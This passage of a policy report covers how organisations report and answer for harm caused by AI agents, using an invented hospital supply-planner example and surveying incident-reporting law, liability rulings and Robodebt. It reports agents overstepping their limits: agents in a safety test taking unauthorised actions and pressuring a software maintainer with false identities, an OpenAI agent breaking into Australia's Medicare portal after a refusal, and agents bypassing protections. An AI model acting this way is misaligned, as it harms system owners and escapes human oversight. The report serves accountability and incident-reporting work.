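The hospital group is a user of AI, so neither American law would bind it even if it were in California. Of the duties in the table, it could face only the one for personal-data breaches today, and only if it operated in the EU or the UK. That duty would probably apply if a planner emailed patients' names to a glove supplier, but it would not apply if a planner left a patient without a drug, because no personal data would have leaked. The AI Act may not require a report in that case either, since a supply planner that uses no patient data probably isn't a high-risk system. Hospitals have older duties to report harm to patients, and under those the group should treat a planner's mistake as it would a person's.

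A White House working group told Axios that AI companies have a national security duty to report incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the published account describes no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for failing to comply.

Article 73 could also miss harm that no single system causes. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on the article for assuming one system, one event and a simple chain of causes. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without an agreement between the sellers. If ten hospital groups' planners all ordered extra saline in the same week, each provider could truthfully report that its system had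 worked normally. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to state that interactions between systems can cause an incident. Someone would still have to notice the pattern, and the saline manufacturer is better placed to do that than any of the hospitals.

### Near misses in British finance

Principle 11 of the FCA's rules already requires UK financial firms to disclose anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice, as FCA's *Reporting operational incidents* explains. More detailed rules in FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), published in March 2026, will apply from 18 March 2027. Firms will then have to report an incident that crosses a threshold for consumer harm, market stability or the firm's own safety, according to Today's General Counsel's *UK Regulator FCA Introduces New Incident Reporting Framework*.

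Those rules do not require firms to report near misses. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*, a guide to the rules, defines near misses as potential incidents that someone prevented, or actual ones that a firm contained before they reached a threshold. If a bank's agent prepared 3,000 duplicate payments and a spending cap blocked them all, the bank would not have to report the incident.

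Seven months after publishing the rules, the FCA appeared to change its position on AI. Its chief data, information and intelligence officer said in a speech on 19 October 2026 that the FCA's major-incident rules will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026) called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority, and Legal 500 quotes Rusu as adding that it "is becoming a national security priority".

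The speech and the March 2027 rules are hard to reconcile. The FCA may intend to amend the rules, or it may think that Principle 11 already covers significant near misses. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the guidance released with the speech creates no new regulatory expectations, so it doesn't settle the matter. Until the FCA explains, a cautious firm would report a near miss if it would have crossed one of the three thresholds without the last safeguard. The 3,000 payments might well meet that test, but one duplicate payment would not.

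The argument for reporting near misses is that they come from the same faults as accidents but harm nobody. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise with some safeguards switched off. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm in any of the runs, so a rule that required reports only when harm occurred would not have covered them.

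In October three US agencies published voluntary practices that use the term "control incident" for a significant action in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight without being told to by its operator or an attacker. Eurasia Review proposes that a near-miss report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the event's effects and how people contained it.

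These fields would work for a hospital if the report also recorded which limit should have stopped the plan, and whether a planned safeguard or luck prevented the harm. In the case of the mistyped 120 vials, every limit check passed, so the planner crossed no boundary. If a porter happened to notice the nearly empty shelf and stopped the van, that was luck, and the case needs an investigation the same week because a porter won't always be there. When a cap blocks an order for 40,000 boxes of gloves, the planned safeguard has worked, so the group can count the case in the monthly report.

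### Meta's arrangement with the ICO

A regulator can also ask for regular reports before anything has gone wrong. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the aim is to scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback while the product develops.

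This resembles the hospital's monthly report, except that an outsider receives it. This kind of reporting suits a product that changes often, because an assessment before launch may be out of date after a few updates. It could also reveal a slow trend that never produces a single reportable incident. But the ICO's statement sets out no timetable, no list of figures and no consequence if Meta stops reporting, so the public can't judge how much the scheme will reveal. Meta's duties under data protection law apply in any case.

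The ICO had reason to want information early. A few months before, it had to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about incidents in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and entered outside systems. The ICO confirmed these enquiries when it opened a call for evidence on AI agents.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how notice can fail at several points in a row. On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

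OpenAI later told the government that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following months from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The table uses Australian dates, which put the break-in on 19 June.

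| Delay | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | An automatic alert when an agent gets around a refusal, and someone on duty to read it |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline that starts at discovery: 15 August under a 72-hour rule, 27 August under a 15-day rule |
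| From the email until staff saw it, on 11 September | About 36 hours | A named contact, and a duty on the sender to get an acknowledgement |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline, on 15 September | Just over 4 days | A rule to restrict access while staff check a credible warning |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard, on 19 September | 9 days | A list, written beforehand, of whom to tell on the first day |

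OpenAI already had a record of what the agent had done, but nobody had looked at it, so better record-keeping would not have closed the first gap. The company found the break-in during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this review began after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without that larger scandal, the portal incident might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Article 12 of the EU AI Act would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had also monitored its logs.

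A legal deadline would have shortened the second gap the most, but none clearly applied. California's law binds OpenAI, but the portal incident injured no one and doesn't obviously fit the law's other categories. A report under that law would also have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. Australia's data-breach scheme covers personal information, which the agent doesn't seem to have accessed. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australia's ABC, reports that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. A taskforce is examining gaps in the reporting rules, and the government plans to pass AI safety legislation in 2027.

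The third delay was partly OpenAI's fault and partly the agency's. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it in a daily review. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and complained that OpenAI's was not. An email to the agency's cyber security centre, which worked around the clock, might have started the checks a day and a half earlier.

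Officials repeatedly described the incident as low impact, which was accurate for the stolen information, but the label may have slowed them down. The first written briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but within days the government had set up a taskforce. The risk from late notice also went beyond what this one agent did, because the agent had found a way in that required no password and the portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. Anyone else could have used the same weakness in that time, possibly on a server with more valuable contents if other agencies ran the same code.

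A hospital group can apply this to its own planner without waiting for a law. If the planner gets into a supplier's system, the group should call a person at that supplier within a day, even if it doesn't yet know how serious the intrusion was, and send the details later. The mandate can name who makes the call.

### Too many reports, and too little candour

One objection to these duties is that important reports get lost among trivial ones. *A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'* (Takáts, 2011) models this problem for banks that must report suspicious transactions. If the fine for missing a case is too high, banks report almost everything to protect themselves, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

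A low reporting threshold can cause a safety officer to miss most serious cases. Suppose, for illustration, that ten serious cases occur each month and the hospital group's safety officer has time to read 20 reports properly. With a high threshold, she receives 20 reports, which include 8 of the serious cases, and she finds all 8. With a low threshold, she receives 400 reports, which include all 10. If she reads 20 of them at random, she finds on average one serious case every two months. Sorting the reports by severity would help only if the people who filled in the forms judged severity correctly, and the Australian officials' "low impact" label is a reason to doubt that they would.

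This is a good argument against sending everything to a person, but not against recording everything, since software can log every plan at almost no cost. The monthly report can then count minor events by cause, and only a few kinds of event need a report of their own. The FCA's new rules treat linked events with the same root cause as one incident, so a bank with 1,000 bad payments from one flaw would send one report. This grouping is especially useful because a planner's mistakes often come in batches.

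The second objection is that people hide what they expect to be punished for. Australian officials in the Medicare case worried about publicity. Eight days after OpenAI's email, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. A minister's adviser suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Companies can also disclose an incident while telling readers little about it. Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents but did not name the systems involved. A US official separately said that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form.

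Public incident counts are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. ITWeb reports that one public database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, while OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The two may define an incident differently, but a regulator who relied on the database would have badly underestimated the problem.

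NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. The scheme encourages candour partly because NASA has no power to punish the people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for the waiver.

The hospital group could copy this on a small scale. A clerk or porter who notices a near miss would report it to the safety officer, not to the head of supply. Managers would not use the report to discipline whoever typed the wrong number, but they would still act against anyone who concealed a failure. Regulators could treat companies the same way, imposing a heavy penalty for reporting late but not penalizing a company merely for filing a report. A company's lawyers may still advise it not to report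 if they expect patients or customers to use the report in a claim for damages.

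## Who answers when a delegated plan does harm

Damages settle only who pays. A patient harmed by an AI planner's decision may also want to know what happened, to see anyone who was careless disciplined, and to have the mistake corrected for her and for other patients. People call all of these responsibility, but they often fall on different people, so an organisation that names one "responsible person" for its planner leaves most of them unassigned.

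### Explaining, paying, discipline and repair

In the earlier invented example, a clerk typed 120 vials of a scarce drug instead of 12, so the hospital group's planner moved ten vials to another hospital and left two. Suppose a patient who needs six vials arrives the same night. Her doctors have to use a weaker drug, and she spends three extra weeks in hospital. The table shows one way to divide the responsibility.

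| | Explains | Pays | Faces discipline | Puts it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Why it let the planner move medicines | The hospital group pays the patient, through its insurer | If it ignored warnings or approved the mandate without evidence | Orders and funds a search for similar cases |
| Head of supply, who owns the mandate | How she set and monitored the limits | Not personally | If she knew that typed counts were unreliable and did nothing | Suspends such transfers and tightens the rule |
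| Supply team | What they saw and did | No | For concealment or recklessness, but not for one typing error | Corrects the count and finds more vials |
| Software vendor | What the planner did, from its logs | The group, if the contract says so, and perhaps the patient | Can lose the contract | Adds a check for implausible counts and warns other customers |
| Model developer | Known faults in the model | Only if a fault in the model caused the harm | Regulators can act if it broke the law | Corrects the model if it was at fault |

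The clerk has a lot to explain but bears little other responsibility, because the stock system accepted a tenfold jump without flagging it. The group may owe the patient money even if nobody deserves discipline. Only the group can find the other patients who went without a drug, because the vendor doesn't know who they are.

The group should write these assignments into the mandate before the planner starts work. After an accident, each party has a reason to blame the others, and the clerk has the least power to object.

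### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed for certain machine decisions, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ideas of responsibility don't cover some of what they do.

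Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap isn't inevitable, because people decide which machines to release and who answers for them. The same is true of a planner. The hospital's board could easily have predicted that someone would one day mistype a count and that the planner would act on it, even if the board could not have predicted that the planner would move these ten vials on that Tuesday. TechFinitive's opinion column *AI agents can make changes they cannot own the consequences* argues that authorising an agent in advance moves the human decision earlier rather than removing it.

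Whoever grants a mandate should answer for its foreseeable results. "Foreseeable" has to mean what a careful board would have found out, not what this board happened to know. Otherwise a board could protect itself by skipping the trial and the audits.

This reply still leaves a gap, though mostly in assigning blame. A planner might do harm in a way that no reasonable trial would have revealed. It would then be unfair to discipline anyone, but the group could still explain what happened, compensate the patient and search for similar cases, because none of those depends on finding a guilty person.

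In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people will want to punish someone even when no one deserves it, which raises the risk that they pick a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to the machine is the most likely scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the company behind it.

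One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching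 a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, unlike a clerk who misses an error that nobody could have seen, but the failure had several causes and she was the only person the criminal courts punished for it.

A nominal approver makes accountability worse in much the same way. With the earlier invented figures, 100 of the planner's 10,000 monthly plans are bad and clerks catch half of them. The other 50 go out with a clerk's approval on record. When one of them hurts a patient, investigators can stop at the clerk's approval without asking why she had two minutes and a screen with four fields. The vendor can argue that its product only gave advice. The board believes it has a safeguard, so it leaves the rule alone.

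If the group had openly delegated those plans, an investigator would have had to go directly to the people who wrote and approved the mandate. Open delegation can therefore make it clearer who is accountable than an approval that exists only on paper. This isn't an argument against real approvers, such as a pharmacist who knows the drug, has time to think and can say no.

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss offer a good way to tell the two apart. They argue that oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. They propose that legal duties follow from the decision to delegate, whether or not a person is nominally in the loop. The hospital group could use the same test for discipline. It would punish someone for approving a bad plan only if she had all three, and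 would otherwise hold whoever designed the check responsible.

### What British regulators expect

UK regulators take a similar approach. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent it uses does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and have to compensate the customers affected.

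The CMA also tells businesses to have "a human in the loop", though its examples suggest auditing an agent's work more than approving each action in advance. If an agent handles refunds, for example, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers, and the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions if a problem appears.

On 30 October, the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom followed this with a joint statement about personal agents that act for consumers, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The regulators said that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

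The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in late November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an AI system or buys it. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control them, including in a crisis. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that a business offering regulated services, such as financial advice or payments, must follow financial regulation even if it calls itself a technology provider.

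British finance already held named people accountable for work they don't do themselves. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager answers for a defined area and must take reasonable steps to run it properly. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required managers to perform every activity personally. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, leaves the regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

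Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that reasonable steps for AI include understanding the risks, overseeing the system effectively, and having controls and escalation arrangements that suit those risks. The FCA can fine firms, censure them publicly, prosecute, or ban individuals from regulated work.

If a bank's agent misdirects 3,000 payments despite good testing and monitoring, the bank may still owe its customers their money, but the manager in charge has a defence against discipline for having taken "reasonable steps". How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software vendor Aveni. The November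 wording is still fairly general.

None of this binds the hospital group, which isn't a financial firm and doesn't sell gloves to consumers. But its mandate already names an owner for the planner, so it could copy the regime by agreeing with her in writing what would count as reasonable steps.

### Early rulings

In the best-known legal case on the subject, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

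In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a customer, about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

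The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case concerned a false statement, not a plan that software had carried out.

A German ruling two weeks later dealt with a case closer to full delegation. A business-information website had wrongly reported that a company was about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The website's operator said that software had made the mistake with no person involved. The regional court in Kiel held the operator liable anyway, because it had chosen to publish information without a human decision in each case.

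A software vendor may have to answer for harm along with the organisation that uses its software. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday directly as the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday, and that the law treats delegating it to software the same as delegating it to a person. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, but a vendor whose planner makes the decisions, rather than just applying its customer's criteria, has reason to expect similar claims.

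The European policy think tank interface argues that the law should move further in that direction, shifting responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to the company behind the technology once the car drives itself. The comparison is strong for a planner whose limits the customer can't change, but weaker for the hospital group, which, unlike a passenger, chose what its planner may move and how much.

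Another proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, as companies are. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* notes that this could let the people behind the system escape responsibility too easily. It describes a requirement that those who deploy high-risk systems carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund as more promising. A planner has no money for a patient to claim, and sanctions don't deter it. A fund would at least pay the patient without years of argument over fault, but it wouldn't correct the rule that harmed her.

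### What a contract can shift

A contract with the vendor can move costs between the two companies. The vendor can promise to reimburse the group for harm that its software causes, carry insurance, hand over logs within a day and help to repair the damage. The contract can't remove the group's duties to anyone else. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out, in discussing the CMA's guidance, that sharing risk with a supplier doesn't remove the business's liability to the regulator. A patient can also sue the hospital whatever the contract says, because she never agreed to it.

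Even the financial cost of harm may shift only partly to the vendor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor charges $120,000 a year and the contract caps its liability at one year's fees. If a flawed update injures a patient and the group settles for $900,000, the group still bears $780,000. The group may have no contract with the company that developed the underlying model.

Control over changes to the service may be worth more than a higher cap. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but wants to assess separately a feature that lets it request refunds. The retailer could lose that choice if the vendor has a general right to update its service. If the vendor could switch on drug transfers in a planner the board had approved only for gloves, the group would have to answer for plans that nobody there had authorised.

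A patient may be able to claim directly against the vendor under product liability law, which doesn't require her to prove that anyone was careless. In the UK she would still have to prove that the product was defective, and it isn't clear that software counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is considering whether the Act's definition should include software (*Product Liability Terms of Reference*, 2025). Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 (Law Commission, *Product liability*), and Osborne Clarke expects its final report in October 2027.

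The EU has already answered that question in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI and updates. Member states had to adopt it by December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains, so a planner that a hospital bought last year may fall outside it. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* adds that courts will in some cases presume that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. This would help a patient who cannot inspect a planner. A separate AI Liability Directive would have dealt with fault, but the EU has withdrawn it, as AIhub notes.

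The mistyped count makes the outcome of this route uncertain. The vendor could say that its planner worked correctly and the hospital gave it a wrong number. The patient could answer that a planner is defective if it accepts a tenfold jump in stock without querying it. Until a court decides, her safest claim is probably for negligence against the hospital group, which let the planner move a medicine based on a single typed figure.

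### Robodebt

Software can also do great harm even when its data and code are correct. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme later known as Robodebt used a simple calculation, with no AI, to demand money from current and former welfare recipients. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) explains how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Tax office records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme's software spread that income evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated the difference as undeclared income.

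The method fails for anyone with irregular earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, correctly reports no income and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and the government would demand money she didn't owe.

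Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated a mismatch themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government went from making about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The law didn't allow the government to establish a debt in this way, and officials had many chances to find out:

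- In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Cabinet nevertheless approved the scheme on the understanding that it needed no new law.
- From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the method.
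- In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice. The department never asked for a final version.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, and promised refunds in May 2020. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

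Officials were disciplined late, and lightly by comparison. In September 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

Robodebt's rule was itself unlawful, and automation applied it to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone with enough power stopped it. More accurate software would not have helped, because the program did the sum it was designed to do, and neither would a clerk who approved each letter by checking the arithmetic. An organisation that delegates by rule therefore needs someone to confirm that the rule is lawful before the planner starts, record the reasons, and check again when the law or the rule changes. That person should not report to whoever gains from the savings, since the promise of savings was a large part of Robodebt's appeal.

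The tribunal rulings show a weakness to avoid when designing an appeals process. Recipients who appealed could win, but each win cancelled one debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. More than three years passed between Carney's first ruling and the promise of refunds.

### What the person harmed needs

The patient first needs the notice described earlier, with the reason for her change of treatment and a way to challenge it. Australia's Ombudsman found in 2017 that early Robodebt letters left out the phone number for the scheme's helpline.

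The reasons have to be specific enough to dispute. She can find the mistake in "we divided your annual income by 26" in a minute, but she can't check "our system identified a discrepancy". For the vials, the group can take equally specific reasons from the plan record.

She then needs a person who can change the outcome. Article 22 and similar laws give this right only for some decisions about individuals, but the group can offer it more widely. Lewis Silkin reports that consumers expect human oversight to include the power to alter a result. A reviewer who only confirms that the planner followed its rule will uphold every decision that a bad rule produces, so the reviewer should also look at the underlying facts. It also helps if the group has to prove its decision was right, because the group holds the records.

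Finally, the group should put right all similar cases without waiting for complaints. Suppose, in the invented example, that staff search the plan records and find 60 transfers in the past year that relied on a typed count. They compare each count with deliveries and prescriptions, and find that four were badly wrong and one other patient went without a drug. She had not complained because she did not know this had happened. The group tells her, offers the same compensation, and asks the vendor to warn other hospitals that use the planner.

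A search like this costs money, some of it spent on cases where nobody suffered. That cost justifies keeping records that software can search by cause, but not waiting for complaints, which would have found at most one of the two patients. To make sure that searches happen, the group can let its appeals reviewer suspend a rule for a class of plans, not just reverse one decision. It can also require the board to reply in writing within a month whenever she finds a rule at fault.
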